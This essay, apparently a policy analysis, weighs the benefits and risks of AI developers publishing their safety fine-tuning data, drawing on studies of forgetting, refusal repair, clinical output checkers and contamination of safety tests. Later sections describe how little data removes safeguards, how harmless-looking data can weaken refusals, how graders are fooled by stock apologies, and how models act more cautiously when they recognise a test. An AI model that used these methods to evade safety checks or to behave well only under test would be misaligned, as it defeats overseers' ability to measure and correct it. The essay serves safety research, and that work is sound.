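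Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pre-trained their own small models, so they could compare generated data with the actual pre-training data. When they fine-tuned one of these models on mathematical text, samples from the model preserved its earlier knowledge about as well as its pre-training data did. They then taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pre-training data is unpublished, so they used data from Olmo 3 instead. With ordinary training on this substitute, the model forgot more than it did with no replay.

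The problem disappeared when they changed the loss. Instead of training the model to imitate the replayed text, they penalised it for changing its predictions on that text. At each position, the penalty is

Σ p₀(t) × log( p₀(t) / p(t) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t, p₀ is the original model's probability for the token, and p is the fine-tuned model's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models agree, whatever the text contains. With this penalty, the Olmo 3 data worked as well as Llama's own samples.

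If this carries over to safety, a fine-tuner could use a public collection such as BeaverTails with much less risk, because the model would no longer learn to imitate the collection's bad replies. The developer's replies would then matter less, since the penalty preserves the released model's own predictions. But it also preserves that model's mistakes. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Marek and colleagues measured refusals.

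Fine-tuners can generate the instructions as well. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes giving a chat model an empty user turn 100,000 times and letting it write what a user might ask. This produces a broad sample of ordinary requests, while GR-SAP uses a list of topics to steer the model towards dangerous ones.

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used both the developer's data and a substitute when adapting NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to Welsh, British culture and command-line work. His mix of about 116,000 examples included 15,000 from NVIDIA's published instruction-following data and about 10,000 that the unmodified model had generated. None of his nine datasets was a safety set, but the model's harm score on AgentHarm, a test of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, fell slightly,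 from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning switched off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on. He trained only a small set of added weights at a low learning rate, so there may have been little damage for the NVIDIA and model-generated examples to prevent. The high scores also suggest that NVIDIA's model had little resistance to such tasks before he fine-tuned it.

### Putting the refusal direction back

A fine-tuner can also repair the weights directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that does this without safety replies or further training.

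Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers record the original model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get the refusal direction, r. Pushing the activations along r tends to make the model refuse, and removing r from them tends to make it comply. The researchers found that fine-tuning had weakened this signal by roughly a quarter in a medical version of Llama 2.

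To strengthen it, they change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where α sets the strength of the change and Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. If the layer used to output h, it now outputs h + α (rᵀ Π h) r. A harmful request should make rᵀ Π h large and so produce a strong push towards refusal, while a harmless one should produce almost none.

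Chhabra and colleagues tried this on five models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from its own field:

| Model | Field | Before repair | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | medicine | 28.78% | 11.56% |
| Llama 2 7B | law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | finance | 8.45% | 7.05% |
| Gemma 2 9B | medicine | 20.0% | 5.44% |
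| Gemma 2 9B | finance | 71.83% | 7.04% |

These are large improvements for a method that requires so little. The hospital would need the original weights, 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find the direction, and another public set to calculate Π. It would also need some test questions to tune α and the size of the affected part for its own model.

On 1,000 everyday instructions, the rate of wrongful refusals changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. But few everyday instructions sound dangerous, so this doesn't show how the repaired model would treat a nurse's question about overdoses. Refusal is also the only behavior SPECTRA can strengthen, so it can't teach the model to give the careful answer about the sleeping tablets or stop it from recommending that an app keep its users' personal data.

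### Checking the replies from outside

The hospital could instead leave the model unchanged and check its replies. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) built a checker for clinical models called a sentinel. The model must attach a "safety card" to each reply, a short form that states what kind of advice it is giving, how confident it is and what information is missing. The sentinel then applies 15 fixed rules. For example, a reply labelled as general education may not contain a specific dose, and the patient number in any database request must match the current patient. If a reply breaks a rule, the sentinel usually sends it back to the model for up to two repairs. If that fails, the user instead gets a message to consult a healthcare provider, and the case goes to a clinician.

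Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,920 clinical examples with safety cards and measured how often its replies broke the rules:

| Test | No sentinel, before fine-tuning | No sentinel, after | With sentinel, before | With sentinel, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClinHarm | 23.8% | 40.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PatientSafetyBench | 42.8% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MedAgentBench | 12.7% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

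The sentinel's results hardly changed even though fine-tuning made the model much worse. However, the experiment is a weaker test of lost safety behaviour than it appears from the table, because the increase in violations came mostly from badly formatted safety cards. The researchers found the model's clinical reasoning intact, and adding 400 examples of correct formatting brought violation rates without the sentinel down to between 1.5% and 7.1%.

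The near-zero rates also depend on counting a withheld reply as safe. On one set of 200 scenarios, the sentinel let through only 65.5% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's replies. When the researchers also scored the replies it had stopped, the violation rate rose from 1.0% to 34.5%. A hospital would need enough clinicians to take over the cases in which a reply was withheld.

A model can follow the rules and still give bad advice. An emergency physician reviewed 30 replies from the larger Llama 3.1 70B that the sentinel had allowed and judged five potentially harmful. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. Safety examples about refusing dangerous requests, whether the developer or someone else wrote them, would probably not have prevented these errors.

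A checker like this is most useful where the hospital can write down what it wants. The hospital knows its own rules about doses and patient records better than the model's developer does. The checker also doesn't need the model's weights, so it works for models that the hospital can only access through a fine-tuning service.

### What only the original data could supply

The strongest case for original data concerns situations that a fine-tuner wouldn't think of and that a model wouldn't produce when asked for examples. Rare hazards are the obvious candidate. Fang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that generated data can stand in for the original, and it is useful for seeing where the gap might be. They show that the divergence between the two datasets is the sum of two parts:

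D(original data ‖ generated data) = D(original requests ‖ generated requests) + average D(original replies ‖ model's replies)

where D is again the KL divergence, and the average runs over the original requests. They expect the second part to be small because the developer trained the model to give those replies. For the first, they rely on a similarity score called MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1. OLMo 2's generated requests scored 0.455 against its original ones, compared with an average of 0.293 for three public collections. That is clearly closer, but it's not obviously close. The divergence also becomes infinite if the original data contain a kind of request that the model never generates, and a score based on 10,000 sampled examples would barely register a kind that appears once or twice.

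If one in 10,000 of the requests a model generates on a topic concerns a particular hazard, the chance that it appears among 512 generated requests is about 5%. A random sample of the original data is also likely to miss rare hazards. If one in 10,000 of the original examples covers the hazard and the hospital mixes in 900 of them, the chance of including it is about 9%. To benefit from the developer's knowledge of rare hazards, the hospital would need the whole set, or at least a list of what it covers, and would have to choose the relevant examples deliberately.

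Local law is a less promising candidate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts*, turned Chinese and American court judgments into 5,747 requests for help with offences such as smuggling, illegal gambling and harbouring offenders. They trained versions of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 on public safety datasets, including BeaverTails and WildGuard's training set, mixed with general data. Llama 3.1 became significantly more willing to help with offences in every configuration, and Qwen 3 did not consistently improve. (They compared the models only with their untrained versions, so the general data may have caused some of the decline.)

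The public datasets clearly didn't solve the problem, and the developers' own data don't seem to have either. Wang and colleagues tested ten models as released by their developers, and most gave assistance in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-4o did so in about 43%. Original data can help a model keep behaviour it already has, but they are unlikely to supply knowledge of local law that the finished model lacks, so a hospital would do better to ask a lawyer for examples.

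Borderline cases are a better argument for original data and a weak point of GR-SAP. It prompts the model for requests that the model refused, so it is unlikely to produce a question that deserves a careful answer. The correction step then shifts the data further towards refusal. Fang and colleagues treat Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as a failure, though many novelists would disagree. They measured harmful replies and task accuracy but not wrongful refusals, so part of the improvement may come from the model becoming too cautious. A developer's original data may contain thousands of decisions about when to help. WildJailbreak, for instance, includes harmless requests that look harmful.

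The hospital could recover some of these decisions without the developer's data. It could write a few hundred borderline questions, have the original model answer them before fine-tuning, and have a pharmacist correct the answers. This would cover the questions its staff think of, which might well be enough for a model that only writes discharge letters.

The same applies to behaviours other than refusal. Bakman and colleagues also trained models on questions about farming and animal breeding, where it is normal to select by sex. The share of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women then rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%, while broader alignment tests again showed almost nothing. A developer's data might include good answers about fair hiring, and mixing these into the training data could prevent the problem. But a breeder fine-tuning a model wouldn't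 know to look for them without first testing it on hiring. Once the breeder knows about the problem, they can write suitable examples themselves or put a few good answers in the prompt, which Bakman and colleagues found also reduced the effect substantially. A broad test for such side effects may therefore be more useful to fine-tuners than the developer's original examples.

### An experiment that would settle the question

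The experiment needs a model whose original data are available and which loses a lot of safety when fine-tuned. A larger loss lets researchers detect the same proportional difference with fewer test requests. To tell harmful scores of 0.6% and 0.5% apart, they would need about 86,000 requests for each version of the model. For 12% and 10%, they would need about 3,800. These figures assume separate random samples of requests and an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

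They could take a finished Olmo 3 or Nemotron model, raise the learning rate until ordinary fine-tuning does real damage, and then compare equal numbers of safety examples from different sources:

- original requests with the developer's replies
- original requests with the model's own replies
- generated requests with the model's own replies
- public requests and replies from a collection that the developer did not use.

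They would run each version with and without correction by the same guard model, then have a different guard model and some human reviewers grade the results. The tests should include the rarest topics in the original data, borderline questions, offences under local law, and Bakman and colleagues' questions about privacy and equality.

If the first two versions do equally well, developers could share their requests and keep their replies private. If generated requests also do as well on the rare topics, fine-tuners have little reason to ask for the original data. If the original requests do clearly better on those topics, the case for sharing is much stronger than it is on current evidence. Meta or Alibaba could run the same comparison on their own models and publish the scores without releasing any examples.

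## How published data could help someone remove safeguards

If a developer publishes its safety examples, people who want a model's help with fraud or weapons can download them too. Some examples may contain harmful material. The collection as a whole also shows which requests the developer prepared the model for, and it might help someone choose training data that weakens the safeguards.

### Harmful material in the data

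Readers would learn almost nothing from the rejected reply to the ward clerk, which suggests guessing a colleague's password. The worry is that someone will train a model to prefer the rejected replies, which they can already do with the unsafe replies in BeaverTails.

Published unsafe replies also help people who build defences. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used unsafe replies from SafeRLHF, a public dataset, to filter Tulu 3, a public post-training set of 939,343 examples. They estimated how training on each Tulu 3 example would change a model's weights, then removed the 20% of examples whose estimated effect most closely matched that of the unsafe replies. Training on the remainder reduced the success rate of a standard automated attack by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and largely preserved their other abilities. The removed examples included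 failed tool calls and stories with arithmetic in them, which a filter for harmful content would probably miss.

Specialist content is a more serious problem. A rejected reply in which an expert correctly explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous can help a reader who never trains a model. It could also undo one of the few safeguards that work fairly well on open-weight models, which is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, this safeguard can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a similar figure for text about biological hazards.

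A model trained on filtered data is safer because it lacks dangerous knowledge, and a published dataset could supply that knowledge. Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. They also note that filtering works for whole scientific fields but much less well for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A malicious user can use almost any harmful examples to make a model willing to help, but to give it missing expertise, they have to find material that contains it.

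### Knowledge of what the safeguards cover

Someone who reads a safety dataset can look for subjects, languages or kinds of request that it leaves out. These gaps are only a rough guide to what the model will comply with, because it may refuse requests unlike any in its training data and comply with some that are well covered. Testing the model directly is usually easier, as Wang and colleagues did by sending it requests based on court judgments.

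Published data can explain why a weakness exists. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) separated the dangerous subject of 2,134 harmful requests from the surrounding phrasing, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 gave more harmful replies when the phrasing was included. In the published instruction data for the OLMo models, phrases that made requests succeed were more common than phrases that did not. The researchers could not repeat this analysis for other model families because their data are private.

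A malicious user could run the same search. But the weakness also appeared in models whose data was private, so trying a few common phrases would have been enough to find it. Defenders probably gained more from the explanation, because it suggested a remedy. Xiao and colleagues rewrote 50 public safety examples in the style of the fine-tuning data and mixed them into 10,000 task examples. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write legal documents, its harmful score on requests in that style rose by 56.7 points without safety examples, rose by 9.6 points with ordinary ones, and fell by 8.6 points with the rewritten ones. The hospital could try this with requests phrased like its ward notes.

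### Similar data and weaker safeguards

The main argument for secrecy comes from Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They suspected that fine-tuning damages safeguards more when the new data resemble the examples that taught the model to be safe, because both then act on the same weights. To test this, they trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations together with safety examples. The safety examples came from a pool of 7,774 harmful BeaverTails prompts, with replies from Llama 2 7B Chat.

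To measure similarity, they ran the safety examples and the later task's examples through a model without safety training and recorded its activations at the last token. The similarity between a safety example x and a task with n examples z₁, …, zₙ is

s(x) = (1/n) × Σ cos( f(x), f(zᵢ) )

where f gives the activations and cos is the cosine of the angle between two sets of them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The researchers aligned separate models on the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, on the least similar ones, and on a random selection.

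They then fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets: Alpaca, the SAMSum dialogues, 100 harmless requests for lists, or 100 openly harmful examples. They also tried two defences. One mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, making up 3% of the two large datasets and 10% of the two small ones. The other trains the model to respond safely when a secret phrase is present. These are the harmful scores for the models aligned on 5,000 examples, without a defence and with added safety examples:

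| Later data | No defence, similar set | No defence, dissimilar set | Safety examples added, similar set | Safety examples added, dissimilar set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 44.67% | 39.67% | 27.67% | 17.33% |
| SAMSum | 39.00% | 35.67% | 4.33% | 2.00% |
| Harmless lists | 74.33% | 71.67% | 69.67% | 58.67% |
| Openly harmful | 67.00% | 69.67% | 46.67% | 40.67% |

Hsiung and colleagues say in their abstract that low similarity reduces the harmful score by up to 10.33 points. This matches the result for Alpaca with added safety examples (27.67% against 17.33%) and a result for the larger Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on SAMSum without a defence. But they also found larger gaps, of 11 points for the list data with added safety examples and 20 points in one comparison on Gemma 2 2B.

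Without a defence, the gaps for Llama 2 7B were much smaller. They ranged from −2.67 to 5 points with 5,000 examples and from 0.34 to 7.33 with 1,000, and averaged 2.6 points over all eight comparisons. Judging by the percentages, there were about 300 test requests, so even a gap of 7 points on one comparison could be due to chance. But across all the models tested, the dissimilar set did better in 35 of 36 comparisons without a defence, so the choice of safety examples seems to matter.

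It is less clear that similarity makes safety training wear off faster. The larger Llama model and both Gemma models were already safer before fine-tuning when aligned on the dissimilar examples. The gap averaged 4.5 points before fine-tuning and 6.0 points after, across the four Llama and Gemma models and both set sizes. Most of the difference may therefore come from the dissimilar examples being better safety examples. Using more examples also mattered at least as much as choosing dissimilar ones. When the researchers aligned Llama 2 7B on the whole pool, including the similar examples, its harmful score after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.33%, lower than with either set of 5,000.

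An independent test did not support the selection rule. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) aligned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 BeaverTails examples and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, in most runs with some harmful examples mixed in. The least similar safety examples gave an average harmful score of 76.7%, against 65.1% for random ones. On a second safety dataset the two were about equal (29.3% and 29.5%). Liu and colleagues were promoting their own selection method, and they probably used the original BeaverTails replies, which vary in quality. Still, the rule did about 12 points worse than random selection on the first dataset, so it isn't a reliable guide to which data are dangerous to publish.

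### Whether secrecy would help

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that developers should keep alignment data confidential, because otherwise malicious users could build fine-tuning data that resemble it. Their experiment did not test this. It varied how similar the safety examples were to a fixed task, but a malicious user would have to adapt the task to safety examples the developer had already chosen. They also did not compare someone who had seen the alignment data with someone who had not. The models were small and mostly old (the largest had 13 billion parameters), and they acknowledge that their procedure may not reflect commercial developers' multi-stage training.

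Their preliminary experiment is evidence against relying on secrecy. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, whose alignment data are private, on 100 harmless examples that resembled one another. Its harmful score rose from 0% to 56.3% with examples from Alpaca and to 68.7% with examples from Dolly. A set of 100 openly harmful examples raised it only slightly more, to 75%. The researchers chose the harmless examples using only public data and the model itself.

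Similarity also makes little difference to a determined attack. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on the openly harmful examples. The models aligned on similar and on dissimilar examples both started at about 21%. At the first test, after five steps, they had reached 73.3% and 70.3% respectively. A malicious user who knew exactly which data to imitate would have gained three percentage points over one who faced the most dissimilar safety examples.

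The other recommendation in the paper works better if developers share their alignment data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning service compare a customer's data with the alignment data of several models and choose the model whose data are least similar. A hospital with downloaded weights could do the same only if it had the alignment data or each developer ran the comparison for it.

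The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Two teams would get the same model and budget, but only one would get the alignment data. If that team removed the safeguards using much less of its budget, or got more harmless-looking examples past a fine-tuning service's filter, the case for keeping the data confidential would be much stronger.

### How much risk publication adds

The relevant measure is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. For an open-weight model whose main safeguard is refusal, publishing ordinary safety data probably adds very little of it.

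Removing such safeguards already takes little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists earlier studies in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and that of other models with about 100 examples. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist tampering. Many users don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves, because others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

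For the largest models, computing power and expertise are more likely to be the obstacle than training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that these needs confine the risk mainly to well-resourced groups, although one group can share its altered copy with everyone else. A group that can afford to fine-tune such a model can presumably also write or download 100 harmful examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data holds people back. Their doubt is most relevant to models that lack dangerous knowledge, because good data on dangerous subjects are scarce.

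A closed model is better protected because its developer can screen the data customers upload for fine-tuning, though researchers have removed safeguards through a fine-tuning service. Openly harmful data are the easiest to catch, so a malicious user has more reason to look for harmless-looking data that do the same damage. Reddy and colleagues cite a study in which 100 such examples, chosen for their effect on the model's weights, raised the harmful score above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

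That kind of selection normally requires the model's weights. Users of a closed model would have to select the examples on a different model, and Reddy and colleagues found that such measurements don't always carry over from one model to another. The closed model's alignment data might help them choose better examples. Nobody has measured how much it would help, but this is the most plausible way that publishing ordinary examples would add risk. A company that uses the same safety data for its open and closed models would have to consider the risk to the closed ones before publishing that data.

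The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that many small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. This matters less for refusals on open-weight models, which already provide little protection, than for specialist knowledge, where several datasets that each reveal a little could together teach what none of them teaches alone.

### Which parts of a dataset carry which risk

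A developer doesn't have to treat its safety data as a single object. The added risk of publishing each part is roughly as follows, though the ratings are judgements and nobody has measured them directly:

| Part of the dataset | What a malicious user could gain | Open-weight model | Closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday risky requests with safe replies | an idea of what the safeguards cover | very low | low |
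| Harmless instructions used in the same training | help in choosing data that weaken refusals | very low | low to moderate |
| Rejected replies about everyday harms | ready-made harmful training data | low | low if the service screens uploads |
| Prompts that have got past the safeguards | working attacks | low | high until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Specialist hazardous content | instructions for a person, or knowledge the model lacks | high | high |

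A public release also has to leave out secret phrases, like the one in the second defence that Hsiung and colleagues tried, because that defence assumes that malicious users don't know the phrase.

Some researchers already sort their releases this way. *DACE* (2026), a project that trains an attacking model against a defending one, publishes its attack prompts with the operational details removed, shares the full versions only with those who agree not to misuse them, and withholds the attacking model. Biosecurity researchers have similarly proposed grading biological data by hazard.

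Developers have to sort the data example by example, because a dangerous detail can be in the request as well as the reply. A user might paste in most of a laboratory protocol and ask the model to correct the last step. The safe reply is a refusal, but publishing the pair would still publish the protocol. A hospital should lose very little if developers remove such pairs, since it mainly needs examples about medicines, self-harm and patient records. Removing all rejected replies would be a greater loss, because preference training cannot work without them, and most rejected replies about everyday harms reveal nothing that is hard to find.

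## Effects on safety tests and on reproducible research

Before the hospital lets doctors use its fine-tuned model, it should send the model risky requests and count the unsafe replies. The count is only useful if it predicts how the model will respond to requests the model has not seen. Published safety examples can make the count a worse predictor, even if they contain nothing dangerous. They may include the test questions, teach a way of refusing that automatic graders wrongly score as safe, or help someone train a model to do well on one particular test. But published data let researchers find out why a model behaves as it does, which is much harder when the data are private.

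### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is overlap between training data and test items that makes a test result look better than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Suppose 60% of the prompts in a safety test resemble examples that the hospital mixed into its training data. The model fails 2% of those and 20% of the rest. The test then reports a failure rate of

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 1.2% + 8% = 9.2%

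which is less than half the model's failure rate on unfamiliar requests. The 9.2% would be a good forecast if 60% of real requests also resembled the safety examples. But people who write tests and people who build safety datasets often draw on the same public collections, and nurses don't. To recover the 20%, someone has to know which prompts to set aside.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items get into training data. Developers may collect a test's files, or blog posts that discuss its questions, when they gather text from the web. They may also fine-tune on instruction data that include similar questions, or train on test items to raise a score.

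Developers try to remove such overlap before training. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical check. The developers look for exact copies of test items, then for shared runs of eight tokens, and flag an item if more than half of its tokens match a passage in the training data. Finally, they convert the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, which should catch paraphrases.

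These checks miss a lot of overlap. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers removed overlap with known tests before training, then afterwards compared the tests with all 736,803 texts in the training corpus. They found that 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0 still overlapped, and 176 had substantial word-for-word matches. A Russian test of prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to take control of a model) had 27.1% overlap. The English version, translated from the same items, appeared to have only 0.07%, because the check compares wording and can't recognise a translation. So a low overlap figure may only mean that the check was too weak. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the same point about paraphrases and synthetic data, which can remain after a developer has deleted every exact copy.

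### Replies that sound safe

Most studies of fine-tuning use another model to grade the replies, and some graders' verdicts depend partly on how a reply sounds. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), researchers added "I can't help with that" to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4o-mini then changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.5% when it graded the same text twice. Claude changed 0.4%. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that companies use in products, did worse when the added opening described an educational course, and passed 12.3% of the harmful replies.

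Earlier work found similar weaknesses. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested graders by adding apologies to replies, because models often apologise when they refuse. According to a summary in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), such wording could shift graders' safety preferences by up to 98%. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote replies as stories while keeping their meaning. The share of unsafe replies missed then rose by 12 percentage points for WildGuard, the grader that Fang and colleagues used, and by 24 points for the grader that comes with the HarmBench test.

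This matters for sharing because stock refusals train a model to produce the phrases that mislead graders. The work on the first few tokens of a reply showed that a model can learn to open with an apology without learning much about what should follow. A fine-tuned model might therefore apologise, give the harmful answer anyway, and pass the safety test. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, because the researchers in these experiments altered the replies themselves. Stock refusals from a public collection would cause the same problem, so it is a better argument for varied replies and stronger graders than for keeping the developer's data private. The hospital could check for the problem by deleting the first sentence of each reply and grading the rest again, and by having a nurse read some of the replies that passed.

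### Training for a known test

A fine-tuner who knows the test can raise the score with very little data. In the privacy experiment by Bakman and colleagues, 50 good answers to the relevant questions were enough to return models to about their original rates. Someone who copied 50 such questions from a published test could improve the score similarly without learning how the model behaves in other situations.

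This can also happen without copying. If the hospital tries ten mixing ratios and keeps the model that scores best on a public test, it has partly fitted the model to that test. If a developer draws its training examples and its own safety tests from one pool, publishing the examples would make this easier, because fine-tuners could see roughly what the tests look like.

MLCommons (2026), a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, says many large developers have policies against training on test data but still find it difficult to keep it out of their training sets. It cites BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, which gave 26 benchmarks a median score of 5 out of 100 for how long they stay informative.

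Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The models may therefore simply be more careful when a prompt stresses that the answer matters.

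The researchers also asked 37 models to tell test conversations from real ones. Twenty-four did better than chance, and instruction training improved this ability more than size did. Some of them were mostly recognising the format, since Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped to about chance when the format no longer revealed a prompt's purpose. Safety examples that look like benchmark questions could plausibly teach a model to be careful only with that format, though this experiment did not test that.

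Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes state that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found such statements in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the test. The researchers then identified 5,000 of the model's roughly 1.8 million neurons (single values inside its layers) whose activity differed most when the model mentioned a test. Holding those neurons at their usual level for other text reduced the rate of such statements to at most 1.4%.

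In one of the models, QwQ-32B, this also reduced refusals. The statements themselves accounted for only 4–10% of the decrease, so it is weak evidence that the model refuses because it thinks someone is watching. About half of the decrease occurred because the same neurons also push the model directly towards refusal. The rest could reflect unstated awareness of the test or other internal changes.

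Feng and colleagues also compared the published stages of Olmo 3. The model mentioned tests about as often after preference training as after supervised fine-tuning, and much more often after reinforcement learning. So mixing in a developer's supervised safety examples seems unlikely to make a model recognise tests much more often, though mixing in the reinforcement-learning prompts might.

Keeping alignment data private doesn't prevent models from recognizing tests either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Claude 4.6, a closed model, so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator Apollo Research concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

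### Secrecy also hides contamination

If a developer's safety examples overlap with a test, its own model's score on that test is inflated even before anyone shares the data. Sharing can spread the problem to the hospital's model and to future models trained on text from the web, but it also lets outsiders find the overlap. In the worked example, outsiders with the safety examples could sort the test prompts by overlap and report 2% and 20% separately, where otherwise they would see only the combined 9.2%.

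Outsiders can look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour, but this is much less reliable than comparing the texts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes commercial models that could guess hidden wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is difficult to explain unless they had seen the questions. It also cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, training stages and levels of access to the model. *SDEval* (2025) notes that private training data make it harder to assess how well models really perform.

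I think this reply largely defeats the contamination argument for secrecy, but it doesn't require open release. A few independent testers with access to the data could run the comparison and publish the overlap for each test. The developer could also run it and publish the result, as the HiveTraceGuard-Pro team did, though outsiders would then have to trust the developer's method.

### Keeping the test private instead

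Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by hiding the test rather than the training data. MLCommons hides half of the prompts in AILuminate, its safety benchmark. People wrote 24,000 prompts for the first version, covering 12 categories of hazard such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. As the *Robust Assessment Standard* from MLCommons explains, the consortium split them into a practice set to help developers improve their systems and a hidden set for official grading.

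According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the benchmark comes in four versions:

| Version | Prompts | Grader | Can results be published? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demo | 1,200, openly licensed | open, such as Llama Guard | no |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | open | no |
| Online practice | 12,000, under the same licence | private | no |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | private | yes |

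The hospital could run the offline version repeatedly while it adjusts the model, then try the online version, which uses the official grader. For the official test, it would have to make the model available through a hosting service or an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests). The grader combines several models, and MLCommons keeps the details confidential because a developer with a copy of the grader could filter out every reply that would fail.

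The two sets come from a random split, so a model should do about equally well on both. If it does much better on the practice prompts, someone has probably trained it towards them. This comparison would not detect training on safety examples written in the same style as AILuminate prompts, which could improve both scores without making the model safer in real use.

Hidden prompts also become less useful as models improve. MLCommons holds reserve prompts and plans to replace prompts that no longer distinguish well between systems. Its benchmark scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, far above the median, but MLCommons expects the benchmark to degrade without maintenance.

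A good AILuminate grade would not show that the hospital's model is safe for patients. Under the benchmark's rules, medical advice passes if it tells the user to consult a professional, and the grader does not check whether the advice is correct. A fine-tuner could therefore do well in this category by teaching the model to add a disclaimer. The hospital would still need its own private test questions, preferably written by clinicians who have not seen the safety examples.

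Testing a closed model is also difficult because the evaluator normally has to send its hidden prompts to the developer's computers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) described a way around this. Google's model and the evaluators' prompts went into a secure area of a processor, where the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the evaluator AVERI used unreleased MLCommons prompts, while Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The MLCommons prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its family when Google released it.

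The same arrangement could, in principle, be used to compare private alignment data with a private test and release only the amount of overlap. The pilot did not include this comparison, and it would still miss some paraphrases and translations. But it would answer one of the main objections to secrecy without giving anyone the data.

### When identical training gives different scores

Even an uncontaminated test can mislead a fine-tuner who runs it once. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from each, removed anything related to safety, and trained for five passes, saving the model after each one. They repeated every run five times with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the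 order of the examples. This produced 100 saved models, and they produced another 50 by training Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

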